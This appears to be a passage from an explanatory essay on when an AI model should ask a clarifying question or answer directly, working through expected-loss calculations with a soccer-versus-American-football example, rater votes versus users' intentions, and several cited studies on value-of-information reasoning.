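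People seem to weigh similar drawbacks when choosing whether to answer or ask. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" When the customer's preference was unclear and the bar had only a few drinks, people tended to list them all. When the list was longer, they more often asked what the customer wanted. In a second experiment, 120 people imagined following instructions such as getting a pot from "the cabinet". They were more inclined to ask when there were two cabinets than when there was one, but a third cabinet made no clear difference. That fits a rule of asking once the chance of a wrong guess passes some threshold, since a guess between two cabinets is already wrong half the time. They were also somewhat more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down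 the wrong door.

Listing every answer adds a third option to the rule. If the penalty for making the user read two dates is only 0.5, response C, which covers both sports, has a lower expected penalty than asking at a 60-40 split. At 98-2, answering about American football alone still has the lowest expected penalty.

The user's reply may also be unclear or wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised agents, includes this possibility in a formal version of the problem. If 5% of replies lead the assistant to the wrong sport, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, still well below 4.

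Guessing is more reasonable when a mistake is easy to correct. A user who receives an NFL date can write "I meant soccer", and if the total loss from the mistake is 2 units, guessing at 60-40 has an expected loss of only 0.8. But the user can't correct the mistake without knowing which reading the assistant chose, and a long report may not show this even if its citations all check out. OpenAI's rules for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, also distinguish mistakes by how easily they can be corrected. Under these rules, the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking and usually attempt an answer, but take account of mistakes that are hard to reverse, such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse.

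*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates the benefits and drawbacks of asking a question before each turn. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked, so some of the gain probably came from how it chose its actions. When simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often estimated that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt this way, and they asked less as they spent more effort on reasoning.

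### Raters' shares and a user's intention

The rule requires the probability that this user means soccer, which the raters' votes don't measure. De Marneffe and colleagues noted that speakers who use the same words are likely to differ in what they intend, so listeners have to judge under uncertainty. Raters are in the same position as those listeners, and their votes show how they resolved the uncertainty.

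Raters who understand the request perfectly can widen the gap between the vote and what users mean. Suppose all 100 raters know that 60% of users mean American football and 40% mean soccer, and each follows the instruction to infer what the user intended. They will all choose American football because it is the better guess. Under the rule, the assistant then answers, although 40% of users meant soccer. A 60-40 vote reflects a 60-40 split among users only if raters choose the first meaning that comes to mind, and those first meanings are split among raters as they are among users.

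Differences between raters and users matter most when the vote is lopsided. After a 60-40 vote, asking the user what they mean is still the right choice even if users split 85-15, because both readings stay above the 10% threshold. After a 98-2 vote, the assistant would answer without asking. But if the raters all live in the United States and 15% of the assistant's users mean soccer, answering carries an average penalty of 1.5, compared with 1 for asking.

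A particular user's messages may also contain evidence that the raters did not see. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues start with a prior probability for each intention the user might have, then multiply it by the probability of each of the user's messages given that intention. The raters' shares could serve as the prior. A 60-40 split gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of American football. If the user has already asked about tickets for Leeds United, and such a question is 20 times as likely from someone who means soccer, the odds fall to 0.075 to 1, or a 7% chance of American football. The assistant should then answer about soccer without asking, because the expected loss from a mistake is 0.7, less than the loss from asking. The majority label would have given this user an answer about the wrong sport, and the unadjusted shares would have led to a needless question.

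The figure of 20 is invented, and a real assistant would have to estimate it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have language models propose the possible intentions and score how well each fits the conversation, so a model could again overlook a reading outside its own defaults. Users' replies to clarifying questions are more direct evidence, because the person who wrote the request says what they meant. But these replies come only from conversations in which the assistant asked, so a company would also need to have it ask occasionally when the votes favour answering.
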